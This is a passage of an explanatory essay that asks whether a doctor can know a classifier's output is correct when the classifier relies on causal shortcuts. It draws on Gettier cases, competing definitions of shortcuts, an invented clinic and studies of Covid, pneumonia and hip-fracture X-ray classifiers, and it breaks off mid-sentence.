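# Can a machine learning system's output be known to be correct when it relies on causal shortcuts?

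## The question and the ideas it needs

A classifier is a trained computer system that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers built classifiers to distinguish chest X-rays of infected patients from those of everyone else, and several teams reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers in the same way and found that the output depended partly on how the X-ray was framed. When they moved the shoulders up to the top edge of an X-ray, the predicted odds of Covid rose.

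Suppose a doctor runs a patient's X-ray through such a classifier. The output is "Covid", the doctor believes it, and the patient does have Covid. Does the doctor know that the patient has Covid? The doctor may have read excellent test results for the system before relying on it. But the output depended partly on the position of the shoulders in the frame. This position is an example of a causal shortcut, because it correlates with the disease in the data and influences the output but is neither a sign of the disease nor part of how the disease comes to show in the image.

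Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a classifier deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, which requires more than the outputs being mostly correct. Here the user is a doctor, and the question is whether the doctor can know that an output is correct. Whether the classifier itself could know anything is a separate question.

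### How a classifier gets its accuracy

Training starts with labelled examples, here X-rays marked to show whether the patient had Covid. The classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It turns the brightness of the points in an image into a score for Covid. The training program compares that score with the label, then shifts the values slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. DeGrave and colleagues ran through their training images thirty times. By the end of a successful run, the scores mostly agree with the labels.

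Nobody specifies which parts of the picture the program should use. A feature is any property of the input that can influence the output, such as a cloudy patch in the lungs or the style of the letter that marks the patient's left side. If a feature helps to separate the two groups of labelled images, using it lowers the error in the same way whether it is a medical sign or an accident of photography. The training procedure therefore doesn't guarantee reliance on the right features, though Vandenburgh allows that this can still emerge from training for accuracy alone, at least in some settings.

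Accuracy is the proportion of outputs that are correct over a set of cases, and it depends a good deal on which cases are chosen. If 2% of patients have a disease, a classifier that never reports it is 98% accurate over all patients but identifies none of those who are ill.

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on test images that they kept out of training. This helps detect a classifier that has memorised its examples, but it is poor at detecting shortcuts, because the test images commonly come from the same collection as the training images and share its incidental patterns. If X-rays of infected patients are framed distinctively in the training images, they are framed the same way in the test images, and a classifier that relies on the framing will still score well.

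When the classifier is deployed, meaning used on real cases, it may receive X-rays from another hospital where the framing is unrelated to who is infected. The mix of patients may also change. Researchers call any such difference between the cases in training or testing and those in deployment a distribution shift. One such shift, to images from outside hospitals, halved the Covid classifiers' predictive performance.

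A shortcut can also keep working at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some differences in positioning hold across hospitals, so good results on outside images may still rest partly on features that are not signs of disease. A classifier could therefore be accurate in clinical use and owe much of that accuracy to positioning. The doctor who uses it could not learn from more accuracy tests of the same sort whether a correct output amounts to knowledge, because the classifier's accuracy is not in doubt.

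### Justified true belief

Philosophers call knowledge that something is the case, such as that a patient has Covid, propositional knowledge. The usual starting point for an account of it is a definition that Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set out in order to attack. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

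Gettier found similar definitions in books by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and a possible earlier version in Plato. Many writers call this definition the traditional analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), that label is something of a convenient fiction, since it was mostly twentieth-century critics of the definition who stated it explicitly.

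The truth condition means that a false output can never give the doctor knowledge, however good the classifier and however confident the doctor.

Belief here means outright belief, which is close to being sure or having settled the question. A doctor who takes the output as one more reason to suspect Covid, and orders a laboratory test, does not yet believe outright that the patient has it, and neither knows it nor claims to. The hard case is the doctor who takes the output as enough to believe the patient has Covid. Vandenburgh uses "trusting an algorithm" in this sense, to mean treating its evidence as sufficient for belief.

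The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who feels certain for no reason that a tossed coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Philosophers disagree about what justification is. Internalists hold that it depends only on things that are in some sense internal to the believer, such as the person's evidence. Externalists allow other facts to count. Reliabilists, the best-known externalists, look at whether the belief came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs.

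The doctor's belief about the X-ray can be justified on both views. The published test results and the output itself are good evidence, and the doctor has seen nothing that counts against them. If the classifier is also accurate at the doctor's own hospital, the belief came from a reliable process. So the doctor knows, on the three-part definition, that the patient has Covid, even though the classifier relied on the shoulders in the image.

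### The stopped clock

Well before Gettier, Bertrand Russell described a case that challenges this verdict. In Vandenburgh's version, someone looks at a clock that shows 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14. The clock has stopped, but by chance it is 8:14. The belief is true. It is also justified, because clocks are generally good evidence of the time and this one looked like any other. Yet it seems wrong to say that the person knows the time. Looking one minute later would have produced the same belief, and it would have been false.

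Gettier used cases of this kind to argue against the three-part definition. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who validly deduces a second proposition from a justified belief is also justified in believing the second. Most of his readers would have granted both assumptions.

In the first of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket without realising it. His conclusion is justified and true, but he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket, and it is true because of the coins in his own.

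Such examples are now called Gettier cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, they share two features. The justification is fallible (it supports the belief without ruling out error), and some odd circumstance makes it lucky that the belief is both true and justified.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's recipe for producing Gettier cases is to start with a justified false belief, then alter the story so that the belief is true by luck. In the X-ray example, a healthy patient's shoulders happen to sit high in the frame, and the classifier outputs "Covid" because of the framing. The doctor has seen the classifier's good test results, so the doctor's belief that the patient has Covid is justified but false. If the patient is instead infected, but so recently that nothing shows in the lungs, the classifier gives the same output for the same reason, and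 the doctor's belief is true. It is hard to see how the doctor could have gained knowledge from a change that made no difference to the image, the classifier or the doctor's reasons.

Most correct outputs will be less clear-cut than this one. The classifiers in the Covid study seem to have used the lungs to some extent as well as the framing. Where a shortcut goes along with the disease in most patients, the classifier will be right far more often than a stopped clock.

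Vandenburgh also notes that looking at a clock is a good method of telling the time, and the problem is only bad luck in the surroundings, because this clock has broken. With the classifier, the dependence on an irrelevant feature is part of the method itself. The classifier's better record is a reason to think the doctor knows, but a flaw in the method seems worse than an accident outside it, so the comparison with the clock can't settle the doctor's case alone.

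### Where philosophers agree and where they do not

Nearly all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) accept that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. Their first explanation is nearly always that such a belief is true by luck, which knowledge excludes.

A person can know something even if they were lucky to get the evidence for it. Luck prevents knowledge when, given the evidence, it is a matter of luck that the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns a great deal from reading it. The reader was lucky to get the book but still knows what it taught. Similarly, a doctor might be lucky to work at the only hospital in the region with a first-rate classifier, but that luck would not count against anything the doctor learned by using it.

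The mere possibility of error does not rule out knowledge either. Some philosophers have held that it does, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people rarely if ever have evidence that makes error impossible, so on that view they would know next to nothing. The fact that a classifier is sometimes wrong therefore does not show that its users never know when it is right, just as the existence of misprints does not show that nobody learns from books.

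Philosophers disagree, however, about how to define the harmful kind of luck. An early proposal was that knowledge must not rest on any false step in the person's reasoning. This explains why Smith lacks knowledge, since he relied on the falsehood that Jones would get the job. It arguably also explains the clock case, if the person assumed that the clock was running.

The proposal has an odd consequence in the X-ray case. A doctor who assumes that the classifier uses only the lungs is relying on a falsehood, and so doesn't know that its output is correct. A colleague who has never thought about how the classifier works, and trusts it because of its record, may rely on no falsehood. The less curious colleague could then have knowledge that the doctor lacks.

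The proposal has a more general weakness, because a belief can be true by luck even when no reasoning led to it. Suppose someone sees a robot dog in a field that would fool anyone, and believes that there is a dog in the field. There is also a real dog in the field, a few feet away and out of sight. The person's belief is true by luck, although they formed it just by looking.

Some later accounts of knowledge consider what would have happened if things had been different. The safety condition, for example, requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Other accounts require a causal connection between the fact and the belief. Philosophers have found counterexamples to each of these, and no definition is generally accepted. Zagzebski argued in 1994 that her method for constructing counterexamples would defeat any attempt to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true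 belief by adding an independent condition. Timothy Williamson concluded that knowledge cannot be broken down into more basic parts, though he still accepts that it requires safety.

Even the point about luck is disputed. Stephen Hetherington holds that people in Gettier cases do know, but only by luck, and that their knowledge is of poorer quality than ordinary knowledge. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich put such cases to people outside philosophy. Respondents of East Asian or South Asian descent were more willing than those of European descent to say that the person knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats those findings as preliminary, and they are weak grounds for giving up a judgement that almost every specialist shares.

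Hetherington's view would change the wording of the question about the doctor more than its substance. Even if luckily true beliefs count as poor-quality knowledge, we still have to explain the difference between a doctor whose classifier relied on the lungs and one whose classifier relied on the shoulders.

### Four questions about one output

People who argue about classifiers often conflate questions that have different answers. When a classifier outputs "Covid" for a patient, we can ask whether the output is true, whether the doctor is justified in believing it, whether the doctor knows it, and whether the doctor knows that the classifier is reliable.

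Whether the output is true depends only on the patient. If the patient is infected, the output is true even if the classifier produced it at random and nobody ever finds out. The doctor's belief is justified if it has the right support, which is possible even when the output is false, as it was for the healthy patient with high shoulders. Knowledge requires a justified true belief whose truth isn't due to the wrong kind of luck.

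Whether the doctor knows that the classifier is reliable is a separate question, because it concerns many cases and the other questions concern one patient. Reliability is the proportion of true beliefs that a way of forming beliefs produces in a stated range of circumstances. A careful study could establish that relying on this classifier at this hospital gives a true belief 95 times in 100, and a doctor who had read the study would know this. The doctor still might not know that the output for this patient is correct, because some of the 95 true beliefs could be true by luck.

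On many accounts, the reverse can also happen. Most people know that five and five make ten, but most would not know how to justify it if asked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a belief can meet a condition such as safety without the believer having any access to that fact. If that is right, a doctor could gain knowledge from a good classifier without knowing that it is good. Stricter internalists would object that the doctor must be able to access whatever justifies the belief by reflection.

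Keeping these questions apart guards against some bad arguments. A developer who answers worries about shortcuts by citing an accuracy of 95% has addressed reliability, but not yet whether the doctor knows that this patient has Covid. A critic who shows that the classifier uses the framing has not shown that any particular output is false, or that a doctor who had no way of finding out about the framing was unjustified in believing the classifier's output.

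## What a causal shortcut is

The framing of an X-ray is an easy example of a shortcut because Covid does not raise a patient's shoulders. Many features are harder to judge, and researchers define shortcuts in different ways. One definition is based on how a classifier performs when conditions change, and another on how the feature it uses is related to the target, which is the fact that the classifier should report.

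### Two definitions

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. As an example, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing on pictures without it, because it had used location instead of shape.

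At least three rules would have passed the original test. A classifier could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The training pictures don't favour the rule a person would have in mind. To find out which rule a network uses, someone has to test it on pictures that break the pattern, for instance by varying the size of the shapes.

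According to Vandenburgh, a classifier relies on a causal shortcut when its output depends on something in the background that correlates with the target but is "causally disconnected" from it. His example is a classifier that tells gulls from warblers by checking for water in the picture. The definition does not mention performance, so a classifier that never makes a mistake could still rely on a causal shortcut.

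The star-and-moon network relies on a shortcut by either definition, but the definitions disagree about other cases. Image classifiers often rely on an animal's surface texture and largely ignore its shape, so they label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues count this as shortcut learning. But a cat's fur looks as it does because the animal is a cat, so the texture is connected to the target.

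The definitions differ in the opposite direction for a classifier that identifies gulls by the water behind them. Vandenburgh allows that such a classifier could be very reliable in the real world, because gulls usually are near water. It would fail on warblers pasted onto pictures of the sea, but it might pass every test that used ordinary photographs. Whether its rule is a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define it therefore depends on which changes in conditions we count.

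Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define a feature as a shortcut if some causal route connecting it to the target exists in training but not where the classifier will be used. They imagine a Covid classifier trained on X-rays from four hospitals. Some of the hospitals treat more Covid patients than others, and each puts its own watermark on its images, so the watermark helps to predict the disease. The watermark is a shortcut if the classifier will be used at a fifth hospital, but not if it will be used only at the original four.

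That definition is sensible for a developer who wants to know what will fail. It is less useful for deciding what a doctor can know, because it leaves out irrelevant features that keep working. Vandenburgh's definition includes them, but the phrase "causally disconnected" needs some revision.

### Why the feature cannot be wholly disconnected

In a book published in 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle linking correlation to causation. Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than their separate probabilities would lead us to expect:

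p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

According to Reichenbach, two events A and B are correlated only if A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C "screens off" A from B, meaning that once we know whether C happened, learning whether A happened doesn't help us predict B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre company. The leading man and leading lady usually eat together, and on 10% of nights the food is tainted. Each has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on the others, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3%. If we already know that the food was tainted, however, learning that the man is ill doesn't change the woman's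 80% chance of illness.

The principle explains the general pattern but not every instance. When both actors are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is about 88%. On the other nights when both are ill, they fell ill separately.

*Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) discusses several apparent exceptions to the principle. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Some measurements on pairs of quantum particles are also hard to reconcile with the principle, but they have little bearing on X-rays.

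The most important exception for classifiers comes from selection. Suppose that anxiety and body weight both raise blood pressure but are otherwise unrelated. Among people with the same high blood pressure, the less anxious will tend to be heavier, since something must have raised their blood pressure. Selecting people this way creates a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. Papineau responds to the exceptions by restricting the principle to quantities governed by a certain kind of system of laws, with independent sources of variation.

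Even a correlation due to selection has a causal explanation, in how people came to be in the sample. So if a feature is correlated with a disease year after year, we should expect a causal explanation. Vandenburgh concedes in a footnote that animals and their backgrounds are not independent. He treats them as separate partly because we can change either without changing the other. But this is also true of a disease and its symptoms. Something other than Covid can cloud a lung, but a Covid classifier should still look for cloudy lungs.

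A causal shortcut is better defined as a feature that correlates with the target and drives the output, but is neither a sign of the target itself nor part of the mechanism that links the target to the input. For example, Covid inflames the lungs, and the inflamed tissue lets fewer X-rays through, which produces a cloudy patch on the image. The patch is part of that mechanism, so it is not a shortcut. Covid can also lead to a patient going to a particular hospital, where the staff put a watermark on the image. The watermark is also an effect of the infection, but it is a shortcut if it drives the output, because it shows where the patient went rather than what the infection did to the lungs.

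This definition still depends on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classifier that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The background is normally a distraction, because we want the classifier to go by the bird. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the distraction.

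### Six ways for a feature to match the target

Causal diagrams make the possibilities easier to compare. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and a correlation should last as long as the causal relationships that produce it.

**The feature is an effect of the target.** The diagram for the cloudy patch is infection → inflamed lung → cloudy patch. The correlation should hold in any hospital, because the disease affects lungs in much the same way everywhere. The patch can still mislead, since other diseases also cloud the lungs, but nobody would call it a shortcut. The watermark has a similar diagram (infection → choice of hospital → watermark), and researchers do call it a shortcut. Its arrows depend on local arrangements, so the correlation disappears at a hospital with a different watermark.

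**The feature is a cause of the target.** Smoking causes lung cancer, so a classifier with access to patients' records could use smoking to predict cancer. This correlation should also hold at other hospitals. Smoking is a risk factor, so few people would call it a shortcut in a system for estimating risk. It would be a shortcut in a system for finding tumours, because a long history of smoking doesn't show that a patient has a tumour.

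**The feature and the target share a cause.** Steinmann and colleagues treat waterbirds, a standard example of a shortcut, this way. A bird's traits determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so the background correlates with the label. The correlation holds fairly well in the wild but fails in a zoo. People disagree about the example's causal diagram. Vandenburgh suggests that the background may itself influence which animals are there, which would make it a cause of the label.

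**The feature results from treatment.** Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. A classifier can detect the tube instead of the collapse. The correlation between the two should hold wherever doctors treat the condition the same way, but it is missing in undiagnosed patients, for whom the classifier would be most useful. Researchers usually call the tube a shortcut, even though it is an effect of the target.

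**The clearest shortcuts rely on correlations that come from how the data were assembled.** Suppose all the waterbird pictures in a collection carry a photographer's signature and none of the landbird pictures do. This correlation exists only because of which pictures someone put in the collection, so it won't hold in deployment. The Covid classifiers had a similar problem, because their images of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. An attacker can also create such a correlation by adding training images with a small coloured patch and a false label.

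**The feature matches the target by chance.** In a small set of X-rays, the patients with Covid might have an unusual number of ribs more often than those without it. Bellamy and colleagues use the number of ribs as their example of an irrelevant feature, and expect training to discard it once there is enough data. The match should disappear in the next batch of images, so an ordinary test would usually expose it. Most researchers would call this overfitting.

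The cloudy patch, the watermark and the chest drain are all effects of disease, so the direction of causation does not determine whether a feature is a shortcut. The patch and the drain can both keep predicting disease for as long as the classifier is used, so a feature's continued reliability in deployment does not determine it either.

### Shortcuts and their neighbours

Overfitting, as in the ribs example, shows up on new examples from the same source as the training data. A classifier that relies on a shortcut does well on those examples but may fail on examples from other sources.

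A confounder is a common cause that makes two other things correlate. In the waterbird example, Steinmann and colleagues describe the bird's traits as the confounder and the water as the shortcut. Some machine learning papers call the water itself a confounder, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against. A shortcut can also exist without a confounder. If A causes B and B causes C, A predicts C without any common cause, but it stops predicting C if something else takes control of B.

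A proxy stands in for what we can't easily measure or haven't recorded. Amazon built a hiring tool from past hiring decisions, and the tool favoured men. According to Geirhos and colleagues, removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the system could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. The college was a proxy for gender, and gender was a shortcut for predicting strong candidates. People also choose proxies deliberately, as when a doctor takes a pulse to measure heart rate. Such a proxy is not a shortcut, because it is part of the right mechanism.

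It is less clear whether adversarial examples result from shortcuts. These are inputs with tiny changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier go wrong, such as a picture that looks exactly like a horse but that the classifier labels a dog. The changes disturb faint patterns that predict the right label well in ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues think adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning.

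Whether people can see a feature is weak evidence of how it is connected to the target. A pattern they cannot see may be a real sign from the animal, or it may come from the equipment. Bellamy and colleagues describe a faint signature that each manufacturer's scanners leave on X-rays. This signature becomes a shortcut if hospitals with different kinds of patients buy different scanners.

### How researchers use the idea

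In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, because it arose by chance or from a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 65 papers and found that researchers often judge correlations by other standards: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds for new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm. Many of the papers define the term loosely and use one or more of these standards to explain why a correlation is a problem.

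The standards can conflict with the causal definition. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The correlation between tides and brightness is spurious in the statistical sense, since brightening the night would not change the tides. But it is also stable and useful for predicting the tides.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data alone and usually reflects what the developer or user wants. The waterbirds example shows that the choice of task does depend on what they want. But once we decide that a classifier should detect disease in the lungs, whether its output depends on the lungs or on a watermark is a matter of fact.

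Some of the standards also matter more than others in deciding whether a doctor knows something. A classifier that used a real trace of disease that no radiologist had ever noticed would fail the standard of doing what a person would do, but that alone is no reason to deny that its users gain knowledge. A harmless shortcut raises the same doubts about knowledge as a harmful one.

### An invented clinic

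Suppose a clinic X-rays 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The staff send patients who look unwell to a separate room, where the X-ray machine prints a marker in the corner of each image. The marker appears on the images of 190 ill patients and 40 healthy ones. The clinic's classifier uses only the marker, and outputs "ill" if it is there and "healthy" if it isn't.

Later the clinic starts sending patients to whichever room is free. The marker still appears on 23% of images, but it is now independent of illness, so it appears on 23% of the 200 ill patients' images and 23% of the 800 healthy patients' images.

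| | Marker goes with illness | Marker independent of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with marker | 190 | 46 |
| Ill, without marker | 10 | 154 |
| Healthy, with marker | 40 | 184 |
| Healthy, without marker | 760 | 616 |
| Correct outputs | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 662 of 1,000 (66.2%) |
| Correct among "ill" outputs | 190 of 230 (83%) | 46 of 230 (20%) |

Under the old arrangement, an output of "ill" raised the probability of illness from 20% to 83%. Under the new one, the probability stays at 20%, so the doctor learns nothing from the output. The accuracy of 66.2% makes the classifier look more useful than it is, because most patients are healthy and most images have no marker. A classifier that always said "healthy" would be right 80% of the time.

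The classifier and the disease are the same in both columns. A test on images from the old arrangement would still have shown 95% accuracy.

### A shortcut that keeps working

When a shortcut fails in deployment, it is easy to explain why the doctor lacks knowledge, since the classifier is no longer reliable. Suppose instead that the clinic never reorganises its rooms. Patients who look unwell still get the marker, and the classifier stays 95% accurate for as long as the clinic uses it. By Bellamy and colleagues' definition, the marker isn't a shortcut in this clinic, because the causal route from illness to marker is the same in training and deployment. Yet the marker is still neither a sign of disease in the lungs nor part of how the disease becomes visible there.

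We can change the numbers so that the doctor's lack of knowledge can't be explained just by the 17% of "ill" outputs that are wrong. If the marker appears on the images of 199 ill patients and only one healthy patient, the classifier is right about 998 patients in 1,000, and 199 of its 200 "ill" outputs are correct.

A doctor who believes one of those 199 outputs has a true belief, good evidence for it, and a method that is almost never wrong. The correlation is not a coincidence, because the staff can see that most ill patients look unwell. But the output would have been the same whatever the patient's lungs looked like.

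## How shortcuts were found and what the tests show

In the invented clinic, we know that the classifier uses only the marker because we set up the example that way. Researchers have to test a real classifier to find out what it uses, because its millions of internal values have no labels. They test it on data from elsewhere or on patients matched for background characteristics, change one feature of an input and leave the rest alone, or use software that highlights the most influential parts of an input. DeGrave and colleagues used all of these methods except matching, so their Covid study shows how the methods work together.

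### The Covid X-ray study

The images came from four public collections. For their main classifiers, the researchers took 408 X-rays of 262 Covid patients from a collection that others had compiled from scientific papers and websites. The X-rays of patients without Covid came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which before the pandemic had released 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at a single hospital. Several published classifiers had used similar combinations of sources.

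Every Covid image therefore came from one source and every non-Covid image from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, separated the two groups perfectly. Janizek explained in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system trained on such data can simply learn to recognise the sources. The usual corrections for such differences fail because neither source contains both infected and uninfected patients.

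The researchers then tested the classifiers on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, 1,596 with Covid and 96,270 without, and the classifiers lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers had expected the Spanish images to be better for training, since they came from one region and one research team. But classifiers trained on them did well on new Spanish images and badly on the original ones. The Spanish images without Covid came from a single hospital and those with Covid from several, and the two collections covered different periods, so a classifier could still use these differences.

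A fall in performance doesn't prove that a classifier used a shortcut, because the classifier might have learned a real sign of disease that was rarer in the new images. X-rays printed in scientific papers are likely to show clear signs of Covid, whereas the labels in the Spanish collection came from laboratory tests, so an X-ray could be labelled positive even if the lungs looked normal. To check whether this explained the fall, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of Covid. The gap in performance remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

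According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers built and audited hundreds of versions of the classifiers. They did this because other teams had mostly published instructions for building their systems, and chance variation in training means that the same instructions can produce different classifiers.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers made saliency maps, which colour each point of an image according to its influence on the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted places where radiologists don't routinely look for Covid: the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added to the image, the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. On one Covid patient's X-ray, the only highlighted region was the diaphragm.

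The researchers next created counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would have to differ to look as if it belonged to the other group. They trained one network to alter X-rays and another to tell the altered images from real ones, so that each improved by competing with the other. They also required that converting an image and then converting it back restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. When the network made an X-ray look Covid-positive, it clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often changed the letters and the edges too. The original classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so they must have been using some of the features that had changed. This doesn't show how much each feature contributed, because the network changed them together.

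The researchers therefore edited some features by hand. They swapped the side-marking letters between an X-ray with Covid and one without it. The predicted odds of Covid (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Because any edit might change a classifier's output, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the infected patient's odds more than the letter swap did, and only four raised the uninfected patient's odds more.

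The researchers tested the shoulders in the same way. In the Covid images, the shoulders tended to touch the top edge, while the images without Covid had a little space above them. All the NIH images were Covid-negative, although Vandenburgh attributes the extra space to Covid-positive patients in that dataset. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders up to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds of Covid by about 700. These figures come from individual X-rays and would differ for others, but they show that features outside the lungs could greatly change the prediction.

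DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of Covid. They argue that shortcuts account for the lost half and some of what was left. Networks can identify a patient's sex, for example, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, even at unfamiliar hospitals, so such shortcuts were available to the Covid classifiers. The shoulder experiment shows that the classifiers used positioning, which also differed between the Spanish groups. But nobody measured how much of the surviving performance came from these features, so "a minority" is an inference.

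These systems probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, although at least one published system, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable imaging systems for Covid, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

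### Testing at other hospitals

Researchers had found the same problem in pneumonia classifiers before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They trained classifiers on images from one or two of these sources and tested them on all three.

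They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The preprint of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports these results:

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
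|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Performance fell in all five outside tests, but only three of the falls were statistically significant. The third classifier scored 0.931 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images, but only 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. The combined test also compared ill patients from one hospital with healthy patients from the other, and the classifier must have done extremely well on those comparisons. We would expect this if pneumonia was more common at one hospital and the classifier could tell which hospital an image came from.

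Some classifiers pass this sort of test. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a Covid classifier with an AUC of 0.82 on later images from its original source and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. At its chosen threshold, however, it detected only about half of the infected patients. Covid is often invisible on an X-ray, so a classifier that relies on signs of the disease may score lower than one that has learned to recognise the source of the image.

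But a shortcut can also pass an outside test if it correlates with the disease at every hospital. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that infers Covid because a patient looks elderly and the disease is more common in older people. He described such a shortcut as "not wrong per se", but a doctor would expect the output to reflect something in the lungs.

Oh and Jin (2026) explain in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* why further testing may not help. If one classifier detects disease and another detects how the patient was positioned, and the two features occur together in every patient available for testing, the classifiers will give the same outputs and get the same scores. Testing at another hospital will expose the shortcut if some patients there have one feature without the other. Otherwise, the new results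 will be no more informative than the old ones.

A single patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy patient could show whether the system detects illness or positioning. By hypothesis, the available data contain no such patient. Researchers would have to edit an image to produce the combination, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. To try either, they would already have to suspect positioning.

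Real correlations are rarely perfect, but a shortcut can go undetected even when the correlation is imperfect. In the last version of the invented clinic, a classifier that relied on the marker would be wrong about two patients in 1,000. One that relied on the lungs might also be wrong about two, though probably not the same two. Both would then be 99.8% accurate.

### Matching patients on background variables

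Another approach is to choose test patients so that a suspected shortcut is no longer correlated with the disease. We can do this with the first version of the clinic, where only 40 healthy patients had the marker and only 10 ill ones lacked it. We choose 40 ill and 40 healthy patients with the marker, and 10 ill and 10 healthy patients without it. Half of each group is ill, so the marker no longer helps predict illness. The classifier that was 95% accurate correctly classifies only 50 of these 100 patients, which is no better than chance.

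Badgeley and colleagues (2019) tested a hip fracture classifier for shortcuts in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounded patient and healthcare variables*. They trained the classifier on X-rays from a collection of 17,587, and it reached an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. When they balanced the test set for patient characteristics such as age, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also balanced it for hospital factors, such as the scanner model and whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The classifier seems to have learned which patients were likely to have a fracture and how the hospital handled them, but very little about what a fracture looks like.

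This design can expose a shortcut that still works, whereas the outside tests need a hospital where the correlation fails. It does require some exceptions to the correlation. The original Covid images contained none, since no patient from the NIH collection had Covid, so a matched set could not have been selected from them. Even in the clinic, matching left only 100 of the 1,000 patients.

Matching also controls only for variables that were recorded. A hospital may record which scanner was used but not how the technician positioned the patient. A classifier that still does well on a matched test set might be detecting signs of the disease or using an unrecorded shortcut.

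### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct way to test whether a feature influences an output is to change the feature and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters and the shoulders. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to systematically audit classifiers that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. A drug usually attaches to a particular pocket in the protein, so a good prediction should depend on the part that forms the pocket. But a classifier could also use patterns elsewhere in the protein to learn which proteins tend to bind drugs in general.

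The classifiers receive a protein as a string of letters, one for each of its amino acids. The researchers used a database of protein structures to find the letters that belong to the pocket. They altered some of these and recorded the change in the classifier's score. Then they altered the same number of letters outside the pocket and recorded that change as well. Repeating this many times for each pair of drug and protein gave a typical (median) change for each kind of alteration, which they combined into a "reasoning score":

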